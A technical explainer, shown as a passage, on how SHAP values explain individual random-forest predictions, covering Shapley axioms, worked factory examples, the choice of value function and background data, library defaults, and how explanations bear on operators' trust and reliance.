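# Explaining random-forest classifiers with SHAP values, and what the explanations do for operators' trust

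## Random forests, Shapley values and trust: the background

A random forest is a machine-learning classifier that averages the outputs of many decision trees. Its output often goes to an operator, meaning a person who has to act on it, such as a fraud analyst who can block a payment or a clinician who can order another test. The operator gets a number, for example a 0.83 probability of fraud, but no reasons for it.

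SHAP values (short for SHapley Additive exPlanations) give a kind of reason for one output of the classifier by splitting it into a contribution from each input feature. The analyst might learn that the payment scored 0.83 mostly because of its size and destination, and that the account's age lowered the score slightly. The calculation is based on the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it.

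The people who developed these explanations expected them to affect operators' trust. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) wrote in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* that an explanation makes a prediction easier to understand and trust. Lundberg and Lee (2017), who named SHAP, opened *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* by stating that a correct interpretation of a model's output "engenders appropriate user trust". Neither paper measured trust; the user studies in the 2017 paper compared feature attributions with human intuition.

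### How a random forest classifies

A decision tree sorts cases through a chain of yes-or-no questions about their features. For a factory machine, the first question might be whether its temperature exceeds 80 degrees, and the next whether its vibration exceeds some level. Each answer leads down a branch until the case reaches a leaf, an end point that holds the training examples with the same answers. A leaf with nine failed machines and one healthy one gives a failure probability of 0.9. Scikit-learn, a popular Python library, calculates each tree's probabilities this way in its *RandomForestClassifier*.

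Single decision trees are unstable. A deep tree fits the noise in its training data, so slightly different data would have produced a different tree. *Ensembles*, the chapter on combined models in scikit-learn's user guide, describes growing many trees whose errors are partly independent and averaging their predictions so that some of the errors cancel.

A random forest needs trees that differ from one another. In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) drew a new training set for each tree by sampling rows from the original data with replacement. Each of these bootstrap samples repeats some rows and leaves out about a third, which can later be used to test the tree. Breiman also had the algorithm consider only a small random group of features at each node and take the best split it could find among them. In scikit-learn, the default group size for classification is the square root of the number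 of features, so a forest trained on 16 features considers four at each node.

Breiman proved that a random forest's error rate is at most ρ(1 − s²)/s², where s is the strength of the trees, the average margin by which their votes for the right class exceed those for the most popular wrong class, and ρ is the average correlation between the trees' margins. The bound is probably loose, as Breiman acknowledged, but it suggests that the trees should be reasonably accurate individually and make their errors on different cases. On a letter-recognition data set, single trees misclassified 19.8% of cases and the forest 3.5%. On German credit data, the figures were 33.3% and 24.4%.

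In Breiman's definition, a random forest combines its trees' outputs by majority vote, with each tree casting one vote for a class. scikit-learn instead averages the trees' class probabilities and predicts the class with the highest average. Suppose three trees give failure probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. Voting classifies the machine as healthy, two to one, but the average is 0.57, so scikit-learn predicts a failure. With fully grown trees the two rules mostly agree, since nearly every leaf holds a single class and each tree's probability is therefore 0 or 1. They disagree more often when the trees' depth is limited. The averaged probability is more convenient for SHAP because it is a number that can be divided into parts.

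Anyone can follow one small tree from top to bottom, but Breiman called a forest "impenetrable" as far as simple interpretations of its mechanism go. By default, scikit-learn grows 100 trees with no limit on depth, so a single reading from a machine follows 100 different paths. Temperature may appear in most of them, at different thresholds and after different earlier splits, sometimes raising the probability of failure and sometimes lowering it.

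Breiman measured the importance of each feature by shuffling its values among the left-out rows and recording how much the error rose. In a data set of votes by 435 members of the US Congress on 16 issues, shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the forest's error in telling Republicans from Democrats. This kind of measure is a global explanation, which summarises the model's behaviour over many cases. An operator who wants to know why the forest flagged a particular machine needs a local explanation, which accounts for a single prediction.

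Breiman also encountered a problem that any method of assigning credit faces when features share information. In a diabetes data set, one feature looked by far the most important and another ranked second. A forest using only the first feature misclassified 29.7% of cases, and adding the second lowered this only to 29.4%. The two features carried some of the same information, so the second added little accuracy despite its high score.

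### The Shapley value

The obvious way to explain a single prediction, hiding one feature and measuring how far the output moves, can fail. Štrumbelj and Kononenko showed this with the expression "1 OR 1", which has the result 1. Hiding either value leaves the result certain to be 1, so each value seems to contribute nothing, although nothing else determined the result.

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a solution to the problem of how to divide what all the players in a cooperative game earn together. The game has n players, and any group of them is a coalition. A function v gives each coalition its worth, the amount that its members can earn without the others. The empty coalition earns nothing.

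Shapley's answer rests on the marginal contribution, the amount by which a coalition's worth rises when a player joins it. That amount depends on who is already there. So let the players join one at a time, in every possible order, note what each adds on arrival, and average over the orders. The average is the player's Shapley value. As a formula, the value φᵢ of player i is

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

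The sum runs over all coalitions S that do not include player i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The second bracket is the marginal contribution. The fraction in front of it is the share of all n! orders in which the members of S arrive before player i and everyone else after.

To explain a prediction, we treat the features as the players. The worth of a coalition is then the model's output with only those features known, minus its output with none known. For "1 OR 1", suppose an unknown value is equally likely to be 0 or 1. With both values unknown, the result is 1 with probability 3/4. Knowing either value raises this probability to 1, and knowing the other as well adds nothing. Each value therefore adds 1/4 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second. Averaging over the two orders gives each value a share of 1/8, and the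 two shares add up to 1/4, the difference between the output with both values known and the output with neither known.

Averaging over orders may look like one reasonable scheme among many. Its special standing comes from a theorem. Štrumbelj and Kononenko state four axioms for a fair division:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to exactly what all the players earn together.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares.
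- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the same players play two games, a player's share in the combined game is the sum of that player's shares in the separate games.

The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies all four axioms. Shapley's original list had three, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, because his version of efficiency also covered dummy players.

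Efficiency lets an operator read the numbers as parts of a whole. Additivity has the least to do with everyday ideas of fairness, but it is very useful for forests. A forest's output is the average of its trees' outputs, so one can calculate a feature's Shapley value for each tree separately and average the results to get its value for the forest.

### A worked example with two features

Suppose a factory has collected 100 readings from its machines. Each reading has two features, temperature and vibration, and a model uses them to estimate the probability that the machine will fail.

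| Temperature | Vibration | Number of readings | Failure probability from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | high | 40 | 0.9 |
| hot | low | 10 | 0.1 |
| normal | high | 10 | 0.1 |
| normal | low | 40 | 0.1 |

The two features tend to go together, and the model responds only to the combination of heat and high vibration.

For a hot machine with high vibration, the model outputs 0.9. With neither feature known, the output is the average over all the readings, (40 × 0.9 + 60 × 0.1) / 100 = 0.42. We assume that the output is 0.5 when only the temperature or only the vibration is known, though both values depend on how one fills in the unknown feature.

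The features can arrive in two orders. If temperature comes first, it raises the output from 0.42 to 0.5, adding 0.08, and vibration then raises it to 0.9, adding 0.4. In the reverse order, vibration adds 0.08 and temperature adds 0.4. The Shapley value of each feature is therefore (0.08 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.24. The explanation starts at 0.42 and adds these two values, which total 0.48 as efficiency requires, to reach the model's output of 0.9.

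Hiding one feature at a time would have given different contributions. Hiding either the temperature or the vibration lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.5, so each would get a contribution of 0.4. Together these add up to 0.8, more than the 0.48 that separates this machine from the average, because the method counts the effect of the combination twice.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko give another way to calculate the Shapley value, which shows how it divides the joint effect of two features. Each feature alone is worth 0.08 and the two together are worth 0.48, so 0.32 appears only when both are present. Neither feature could have produced that 0.32 without the other, so they share it equally, and each gets 0.08 + 0.16 = 0.24. Two thirds of the value credited to temperature is therefore its half of the joint effect.

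People seem to find equal shares intuitive in a case this simple. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) showed a small tree that predicted the risk of a disease to 34 workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. A patient with both a fever and a cough had a risk of 80, compared with an average of 20, and the workers were asked to divide the 60-point difference between the two symptoms. An even split was the most popular answer. A smaller group gave more points to fever, which the tree checked first, and fewer still gave more to cough.

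### From Shapley to SHAP

Statisticians had used Shapley values to rank the predictors in linear regressions before anyone applied them to a classifier's individual predictions. The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* credits that step to Štrumbelj and Kononenko. An earlier version of their method retrained the classifier on every subset of the features. Their 2010 version avoided retraining by replacing the values of the features outside each subset with other possible values and averaging the classifier's outputs. This worked with any classifier, so users could switch to a better model and keep the kind of explanation they were used to.

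The number of coalitions still doubles with every added feature, so Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimated the Shapley value by sampling. Each draw takes a random order of the features and a random instance. For every feature that comes before the one of interest, the procedure replaces the instance's value with that of the case being explained. It then compares the model's output with and without the same replacement for the feature of interest. The average difference over many draws approaches the Shapley value. They calculated that about 65,000 draws per feature would put 99% of the estimates within 0.01 of the true value, even in the worst case.

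One of their examples was a random forest that predicted whether a patient's breast cancer would return. The forest rated recurrence as the less likely outcome. The explanation attributed this mainly to the low number of affected lymph nodes, although the high proportion of affected nodes among those removed counted towards recurrence. The paper reports that oncologists found this type of explanation very useful, but gives no measurements of this.

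*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) extended this approach, and Lundberg and Lee presented the result as SHAP a year later. They observed that six existing methods all explain a prediction in the same form, as a constant plus one number per feature:

g = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if feature i is known and 0 if it is not. The six methods were three earlier Shapley methods, two methods for neural networks, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour near one case. In SHAP, the constant φ₀ is the base value, the model's average output, which was 0.42 in the factory. Each other coefficient φᵢ is the SHAP value of feature i.

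Lundberg and Lee then proved that the Shapley values are the only set of numbers with three properties they considered desirable. Local accuracy, which is another name for efficiency, means that the base value and the SHAP values add up to the model's output. Missingness means that an absent feature gets zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its number must not fall. Any method of the same form that produces different numbers must therefore break local accuracy or consistency.

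The theorem gives a unique answer only after someone has chosen a value function, the rule that defines the model's output when some features are unknown. Two analysts who choose different value functions can both compute correct Shapley values for the same prediction and get different numbers. Štrumbelj and Kononenko treated all possible values of an unknown feature as equally likely. Lundberg and Lee defined the output as the expected value given the known features, and suggested simplifying the calculation by assuming that features are independent.

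Slow computation was the remaining obstacle to using Shapley values with random forests. Lundberg and colleagues removed much of that obstacle in 2018 with a fast, exact algorithm for tree ensembles.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the operator's belief that a system will help in an uncertain situation, and researchers often measure it with questionnaires. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system's advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of people making decisions with AI advice and warned against inferring trust from reliance, or reliance from trust. Some people rely on a system they distrust because they have to, while others express high trust in a system mainly because it agrees with them.

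Reliance is appropriate when the operator follows correct advice and overrides wrong advice. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

The factory example shows why raising trust and making reliance appropriate are different aims. Suppose the system advises stopping every machine with a failure probability above one half, which means the 40 hot machines with high vibration, and that 36 of them would otherwise fail. An operator with complete trust stops all 40 and over-relies four times. A sceptical operator who stops half of them at random avoids about two needless stops but lets about 18 machines fail. A display that increased the sceptic's trust would improve matters here because the advice is mostly right, but it would do damage if the model were bad. Either way, the added trust would not help the operator identify which advice is wrong.

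SHAP values may not help with that either. All 40 machines have the same two feature values, so they all get the same explanation, 0.42 plus 0.24 plus 0.24. Only information that the operator has and the model lacks could separate the four from the rest, for instance that a technician knocked a vibration sensor that morning. An explanation might prompt the operator to use such information. An operator who sees that half of the rise comes from vibration may check the sensor. But the explanation might also look so thorough that the operator stops checking.

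Researchers have to look at decisions as well as ratings to find out which of these happens. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants made a decision alone, then saw the advice, and could then change their minds. The initial answer matters because someone who was right before seeing correct advice, and stays right afterwards, may not have relied on it at all. Cases where the person and the system disagree, and the person then abandons either a mistake or a correct answer, are more informative.

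## Choosing the output, the class and the background data

The SHAP values of a prediction depend on the output being explained, the value function, and the background data, which are the rows that supply values for unknown features. If the user does not choose these, the software uses its defaults.

The Python library SHAP includes a tree explainer for random forests, and its defaults have changed over the years. Version 0.52 came out on 28 May 2026, according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026). A release candidate for version 0.53 followed, with no listed changes to the defaults or the shape of the results.

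### Probabilities and log-odds

A scikit-learn forest averages probabilities, so its SHAP values are in probabilities too. A value of 0.24 means 24 percentage points.

Boosting, the other common way to build a tree ensemble, adds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. For a two-class problem, libraries such as XGBoost add up the trees' outputs as log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). By default the tree explainer divides up that sum, so the SHAP values are also in log-odds.

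Suppose a boosted model gave the same probabilities as the factory model. A probability of 0.9 corresponds to log-odds of 2.20, and 0.1 to −2.20. The base value is the average log-odds over the 100 readings, −0.44. For a hot machine with high vibration, the SHAP values therefore add up to 2.64, or 1.32 for each feature. The base value converts to a probability of 0.39, which differs from the average probability of 0.42 because averaging log-odds is not the same as averaging probabilities. A SHAP value of 1.32 also doesn't correspond to a fixed number of percentage points. The first 1.32 raises the probability from 0.39 to 0.71, and the second raises it from 0.71 to 0.90.

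*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) points out that there is no simple way to convert Shapley values exactly when the model's output goes through a nonlinear transformation like this one. The library can explain boosted trees in probabilities, but only by recomputing the values with the interventional value function. Forests have the same problem if developers recalibrate the probabilities before showing them to operators, because the SHAP values then add up to the forest's original probability rather than the one operators see.

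When SHAP values explain a probability, adding only some of the contributions to the base value can give a result below 0 or above 1, as Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) observed in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. They thought log-odds might be more natural to add, but conceded that people find them hard to interpret, and called the choice more practical than mathematical. If operators see the forest's output as a probability, there is little reason to explain log-odds instead.

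One can also explain the model's error on a case whose true outcome is known. Lundberg and colleagues did this with a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take. They deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The swap was not noticeable in the model's overall error, but the contribution of one room's feature to the error changed visibly when the swap began. Explaining the error helps the people who maintain a model, but it can't be done for a new case on which an operator still has to act.

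### Which class to explain

A classifier has one output per class, and each output has its own base value and SHAP values. With two classes, the probabilities add up to 1 whichever features are known, so a feature that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. For the hot machine with high vibration, the explanation is 0.42 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.90 for "failure" and 0.58 − 0.24 − 0.24 = 0.10 for "healthy". The two explanations contain the same information, but a display that confuses them will show features that raise the probability of failure as lowering it. The natural choice is to explain the class that the operator acts on, which here is failure.

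With three or more classes there is no such mirror image, although each feature's values still add up to zero across the classes. Suppose a forest distinguishes bearing faults, motor faults and healthy machines. A technician may want to know why it gives a bearing fault a higher probability than a motor fault. Subtracting each feature's motor-fault value from its bearing-fault value shows how much that feature contributes to the gap between the two probabilities, because these differences plus the difference in base values equal the gap.

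For a two-class scikit-learn forest, the library returns an array with the shape (samples, features, 2) and two base values. The last index selects the class, in the order the forest stores its classes. If failure is the second class, `values[:, :, 1]` contains the failure explanations for all samples. Before version 0.45, released in March 2024, the library returned a list with one array per class, and `values[1]` selected the second class. `values[1]` now selects the second sample, so code copied from an old tutorial may explain the wrong thing without raising an error. For two-class XGBoost and LightGBM models, the library returns a single set of values by default, with no third dimension.

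By default, the library also checks additivity, meaning that the base value and the SHAP values add up to the model's output. It currently does this only when explaining the raw output, which for a scikit-learn forest is the probability. Version 0.47.1 fixed two problems with this check, overly tight tolerances and a number overflow, so updating the library is a better first response to a failed check than turning the check off. Passing the check doesn't show that the value function suits the purpose, since all three value functions produce numbers that add up.

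### Three ways to treat an unknown feature

The output of 0.5 that the factory calculation assumed for a single known feature depends on the value function. There are three in common use:

- The path-dependent value function follows the tree. At a split on a known feature, it takes the branch to which the case belongs. At a split on an unknown feature, it takes both branches and weights them by the number of training rows that went down each.
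- The interventional value function keeps the known features at the case's values, takes the unknown ones from each background row in turn, and averages the outputs. It ignores whether the combinations are likely. Some papers call it marginal.
- The conditional value function averages the output over the true distribution of the unknown features, given the known ones. Some papers call it observational.

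In this example, a tree splits on temperature first. It gives every machine at normal temperature a failure probability of 0.1. It then splits the 50 hot machines by vibration, giving 40 of them a probability of 0.9 and the other 10 a probability of 0.1. The table shows the tree's output for the hot machine with high vibration under each value function, using all 100 readings as background data.

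| Known features | Path-dependent | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| temperature | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| vibration | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| both | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **SHAP value of temperature** | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| **SHAP value of vibration** | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

When only the temperature is known, interventional values average the output over all 100 vibration readings, whatever the temperature. Half of these are high, so the average is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Conditional values use the hot machines only. Four fifths of these have high vibration, so the average is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The same calculation applies when only the vibration is known, because the data are symmetrical.

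The path-dependent column combines the two. When the temperature is known, the calculation follows the hot branch, where the training counts of 40 and 10 reflect the link between heat and vibration. When only the vibration is known, the calculation still starts at the temperature split, where the counts are 50 and 50 whatever the vibration. A known feature thus affects the weights only at splits below it in the tree. Temperature adds 0.32 when it comes first and 0.40 when second, an average of 0.36. Vibration adds 0.08 and 0.16, an average of 0.12.

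Temperature gets three times as much credit only because the tree splits on it first. A mirror-image tree that splits on vibration first makes identical predictions but gives path-dependent values of 0.12 for temperature and 0.36 for vibration. A forest of the two trees gives 0.24 for each. Real forests will usually fall between the single tree's uneven credit and this equal split. Choosing splits from random groups of features varies the order, but a feature that makes better splits still tends to appear nearer the top.

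A user reported this asymmetry in *TreeSHAP is not exact*, a GitHub discussion of a textbook's description of the method. The user had fitted a single tree to data with two interchangeable features, and the tree explainer gave them unequal values. The explainer does compute exact Shapley values, but for a value function that treats the two features differently. When Sundararajan and Najmi asked what feature distribution the method assumes, Lundberg replied that it was "the distribution generated by the tree".

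The interventional and conditional values in the table agree only because this case is symmetric. For a hot machine with low vibration, the output is 0.1, which is 0.32 below the base value of 0.42. Interventional values divide this difference into 0.04 for temperature and −0.36 for vibration, while conditional values give 0.16 and −0.48. Adding −0.48 to the base value gives −0.06, an impossible probability of the kind that Aas and colleagues warned about. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the two value functions agree only when the features are independent.

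Many users choose between value functions without noticing. Since version 0.47, the tree explainer's default setting has been "auto", which computes interventional values if the user supplies background data and path-dependent values otherwise. Adding or removing the background data can therefore change the values from 0.36 and 0.12 to 0.24 and 0.24. The tree explainer has no setting for conditional values based on the true distribution.

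### True to the model or true to the data

If a model ignores vibration and outputs 0.9 for hot machines and 0.1 for the rest, its average output is 0.5. The SHAP values for the hot machine with high vibration therefore sum to 0.4. Interventional values assign all of it to temperature because changing the vibration never changes the output. Path-dependent values do the same because the tree has no split on vibration.

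Conditional SHAP values give vibration a share of the attribution. A machine with high vibration has a four-in-five chance of being hot, so learning that vibration is high raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.74. Vibration adds 0.24 if it is considered first and nothing if the temperature is already known, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.12. Temperature gets the remaining 0.28.

Researchers disagree about whether that 0.12 is a mistake. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that it is. Their main example has the same structure, except that the two features always have equal values, and the conditional method gives half the credit to a feature that the model never uses. They distinguished the real properties of an object from the numbers entered into a program. However heat and vibration are linked in the factory, entering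 a different vibration reading doesn't change this model's output. An explanation of the program should therefore describe what happens when one sets some inputs and lets the others vary as usual, as interventional values do.

Janzing and colleagues argue that Lundberg and Lee's simplifying assumption of independence had given the right definition, and that attempts to "improve" on it with better conditional estimates were misguided. They ran experiments on linear models and took a feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean as its true contribution. Interventional values came closer to this standard than conditional ones. But for a linear model this standard is the formula for interventional values, so the experiments illustrate the argument more than they test it.

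Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same problem in a linear model of diabetes progression. The model used only three of its ten features, but the conditional method also credited the other seven. They worried that in a fairness audit, the explanation might suggest that a model still used a sensitive feature after the developer had removed it.

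Their other objection is to how conditional averages are estimated. The simplest way is to average over the training rows that match the case on the known features. If the features are continuous, often no other row shares the case's value for any of them, so a single feature identifies the case. Whichever feature comes first then gets the whole difference from the average prediction, and averaging over the orders gives all the features equal shares. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data produced this result. One can count nearby rows as matches, but the values changed with the definition of "nearby", and Sundararajan and Najmi saw no clear way to choose it.

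They also reported that conditional values break additivity, which would be a serious problem for forests. In their example, though, each function's explanation leaves out the feature that the function does not use. If every tree's explanation covers all of the forest's features, the trees' conditional values average to those of the forest, but each tree's explanation then credits features on which that tree never splits.

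One argument for conditional values is that interventional values require unrealistic inputs. In the factory, only one hot machine in five has low vibration, but the interventional calculation gives that combination half the weight. In other data, the combination might never occur. If every hot machine vibrated strongly and no other machine did, some trees would split on temperature and others on vibration, but they would all give the same results on real machines. For an imaginary hot machine with low vibration, the two kinds of tree would give different results, and the forest's output would depend on how many of each it contained. The explanation would then depend partly on predictions that nobody had reason to check.

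In one simulation with ten dependent features, Aas and colleagues fitted boosted trees and compared several methods' estimates with the true conditional values. The average error was 1.18 for both the original TreeSHAP algorithm and Kernel SHAP, a general-purpose estimator that assumes independent features. Their best method had an error of 0.20. They then applied Kernel SHAP and their own method to a model of mortgage default with 28 features drawn from customers' bank transactions. For one customer, the group of features that lowered the predicted risk most according to Kernel SHAP raised it most according to their method.

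The simulation shows that the usual methods estimate conditional values poorly. Neither it nor the linear experiments of Janzing and colleagues show whether conditional values are the right target, because in both cases the researchers measured error against the definition they preferred. The mortgage example shows that the choice of definition matters in practice, since an operator would draw opposite conclusions from the two explanations.

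Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argued that each side is right for a different purpose. People who were refused a loan want to know about the bank's model and what would change its decision. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on loans from the LendingClub site, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and reset up to ten of them, in order, to the average. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default far more than following the conditional one. This was largely to be expected, because a feature's interventional value in such a model is exactly the change in log-odds from resetting it. Real applicants also cannot change one number while everything related to it stays the same. Still, conditional values could lead an applicant to change something the model ignores.

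Biologists looking for the genes behind a drug response care little about any particular model. Chen and colleagues used gene measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values, because conditional values also give credit to genes that the lasso ignored but that are correlated with the ones it picked.

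But an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weight across correlated features, did about as well with interventional values. Fitting it took seconds, while preparing the conditional values took six hours. Chen and colleagues did not test random forests, but a forest probably resembles the elastic net in this respect, since drawing random groups of features at each node makes different trees use different members of a correlated group.

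Chen and colleagues take almost the opposite view of fairness audits from Sundararajan and Najmi. In a mortality model that did not include body mass index, conditional values still gave it credit because it was correlated with features such as waist circumference. Chen and colleagues saw this as a possible way to detect a model that relies on a removed sensitive feature through its proxies. Both views are reasonable, and an auditor may need both kinds of value, but they measure different things. Interventional values show whether the model uses the sensitive feature, and conditional values show whether knowing that feature would help predict the model's output.

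Lundberg described the same trade-off in the GitHub discussion. If two features are perfectly correlated and a model uses only one, finding out which one by changing inputs and observing outputs requires trying combinations that never occur in practice.

Another view is that the answer depends on why the features are correlated. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) considers interventions in the world outside the program. For a linear model with two features, it shows that the causal values equal the interventional ones if a hidden common cause produces the correlation, and the conditional ones if each feature influences the other. In the factory, the common cause might be a heavy workload that both heats and shakes the machines. This approach requires causal knowledge that the training data alone do not supply.

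The dispute continues. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard and does not consider the other, though it acknowledges that the conditional distribution is usually unknown and must be approximated. Sarpong and Commey recommend publishing the value function and the reference data with such explanations.

Interventional values are usually the better choice for an operator who wants to know why the forest flagged a machine. With the temperature-only model, a conditional value of 0.12 for vibration could lead a technician to check a sensor that does not affect the alarm. If features are strongly correlated, though, it is worth checking how often the background data create combinations of values that no real machine could have.

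### Choosing the background rows

The background data determine what the explanation compares the case with. For the hot machine with high vibration, the interventional values in the original factory model change as follows:

| Background rows | Base value | Temperature | Vibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 100 readings | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| the 40 normal machines with low vibration | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
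| the 50 hot machines | 0.74 | 0 | 0.16 |

Each row is a correct explanation of the same 0.9. Comparing with all 100 readings suits someone who asks why this machine is riskier than average. An engineer who already knows the machine is hot may want to know what distinguishes it from other hot machines, in which case temperature should get no credit. Sundararajan and Najmi gave a similar example with loans. If the comparison case has the same age as the applicant, age gets no credit, and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change. They admitted that this adds work, because someone has to choose the comparison and the reader has to keep it in mind. A display should therefore name the group, for instance "compared with all machines this month".

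The simplest background is a single row, which Sundararajan and Najmi call a baseline. It makes the comparison concrete, but the explanation depends heavily on that one row. A row of feature averages is risky for a forest because it may not match any real machine, and because the forest's output for that row generally differs from the forest's average output.

Background rows should normally be complete records. Interventional values break the link between known and unknown features but preserve the links among the unknown ones, as Janzing and colleagues stressed. Shuffling each column separately would destroy those links too and could change the base value. Sundararajan and Najmi gave the example of a model that multiplies two features, which are either both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. Its average output is 0.5, but shuffling the columns lowers it to 0.25.

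SHAP's developers recommend using 100 to 1,000 random rows of background data. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of rows, but smaller samples give less stable results. If the model's output is 0.9 for 40% of the readings in a large log and 0.1 for the rest, the base value has a standard error of about 0.04 with 100 random rows and about 0.01 with 1,000. It is best to save the rows and reuse them, so that a change of sample doesn't cause two explanations of the same machine to differ.

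The library may also use only a sample of the rows it receives. Since version 0.52 it has logged a message when it does this, but Python does not display messages at that level by default. A simple test is to compare the explainer's base value with the forest's average output over the intended rows.

Path-dependent values need no background file because they use the counts stored in the trees instead. Developers therefore cannot choose the data that predictions are compared with. Suppose failures are rare and developers duplicate the failed machines before training so that both classes are equally common. The counts will then reflect a 50% failure rate, making the base value far too high for the real factory. Supplying background data with the real failure rate corrects the comparison, but it does not correct the forest's own probabilities.

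### Categories spread over several columns

Developers often convert a category into numbers by one-hot encoding, which gives each possible value its own column of zeros and ones. If there are three machine types, a machine of type A becomes 1, 0, 0. The tree explainer treats the columns as three separate features, so an operator may see one contribution for "type A = 1" and another for "type B = 0".

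Computing interventional values also creates impossible machines here. When a machine of type A is explained against a background machine of type B, keeping only the explained machine's type A column gives a machine of both types, and keeping only its type B column gives a machine of no type.

The usual remedy is to add up the columns' SHAP values and display one number for the machine type. The overall total still matches the prediction. Aas and colleagues recommended the same for correlated features in general, and sorted the 28 features of their mortgage model into 12 groups. Grouping can also bring related features into the top ten when their individual SHAP values are too small to appear there.

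Adding up the values afterwards still leaves the impossible machines in the calculation, and it can favour categories with many columns. For example, suppose a tree checks the column for type B, then the column for type A, and then the temperature. It outputs 0.7 for hot machines of type A and 0.1 for all others. We explain its output for a hot machine of type A, using a single type B machine with a normal temperature as the background. The output rises by 0.6 only when all three features are known, so each gets 0.2, which gives the machine type a total of 0.4 and temperature 0.2. If the type is treated as one player from the start, it and the temperature get 0.3 each.

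*groupShapley* (2021) groups the columns before the calculation, which avoids both problems because all the columns of a category then become known together. The ordinary tree explainer returns one value per column, so grouping requires a different tool or, with few groups, a direct calculation over all the coalitions. Another option is to store the category as a single column of integer codes before training. The forest then has to split the types by an arbitrary order, which may take more splits, but the category gets a single SHAP value and no machine can have two types.

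## How the tree explainer computes the values

Given an output and a value function, Shapley's formula determines the SHAP values, and the only difficulty is the amount of arithmetic. The tree explainer computes the same values with far less arithmetic by using the structure of the trees. Lundberg and Lee first described the method for path-dependent values in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017). Lundberg and colleagues developed it in their 2018 paper and added a version for interventional values in their 2019 paper.

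### Brute force

The slow method needs the model's output for every subset of the features. For path-dependent values, a recursive procedure computes this output for a tree, starting at the top. At a split on a feature in the subset, it follows the branch that the case takes. At any other split, it runs on both branches and averages the two results, weighted by the number of training cases that went down each branch. At a leaf, it returns the leaf's value.

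The factory tree splits on temperature first. If we know only that the vibration is high, we have to consider both branches. The normal branch ends in a leaf with the value 0.1, and on the hot branch, high vibration leads to a leaf with the value 0.9. Half of the readings went down each branch, so the output is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5. Applying Shapley's formula to the outputs for all four subsets of the two features gives 0.36 for temperature and 0.12 for vibration.

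In a scikit-learn forest, each tree's counts come from the bootstrap sample it was trained on, so the base value can differ slightly from the forest's average prediction over the original training data.

Two features have four subsets, 16 have 65,536, and 30 have more than a billion. For each subset, the procedure may visit every leaf of every tree. With T trees, at most L leaves per tree and M features, the work is O(TL2^M), where the O means that constant factors are left out.

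An older shortcut for trees, by Ando Saabas, avoids the subsets. It follows the case down the tree and credits each change in the average output to the feature at that split. For the hot machine with high vibration, the average rises from 0.42 to 0.74 at the temperature split and to 0.9 at the vibration split, so temperature gets 0.32 and vibration 0.16. These values correctly add up to the total rise of 0.48, but they reflect only one of the two orders in which the features could be added.

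Lundberg and colleagues used the small disease tree from their survey to show why considering features in only one order is not enough. Saabas's method gives cough 40 of the 60 points above the average, because the tree checks for it after fever. They then changed the model so that a cough adds 10 points with or without a fever. The new tree checks for cough first, so Saabas's method gives cough only 25 points, although the model now depends on it more. Cough's Shapley value rises from 30 to 35.

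The 2019 paper proves that, for binary features, Saabas's numbers approach the path-dependent SHAP values as the number of completely random, fully grown trees goes to infinity. In that limit, the paths cover every feature order equally often. A real forest has a limited number of trees and its splits are chosen for accuracy, so some orders are much more common than others.

### From the forest to a single leaf

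The first saving comes from additivity, which lets the explainer work on one tree at a time and average the results.

*Linear TreeShap* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) divides each tree further, into one rule per leaf. A rule outputs its leaf's value if a case meets every condition on the path to that leaf, and 0 otherwise. A complete case meets the conditions of exactly one leaf, so the rules' outputs add up to the tree's output. By additivity again, a feature's SHAP value for the tree is the sum of its SHAP values for the rules.

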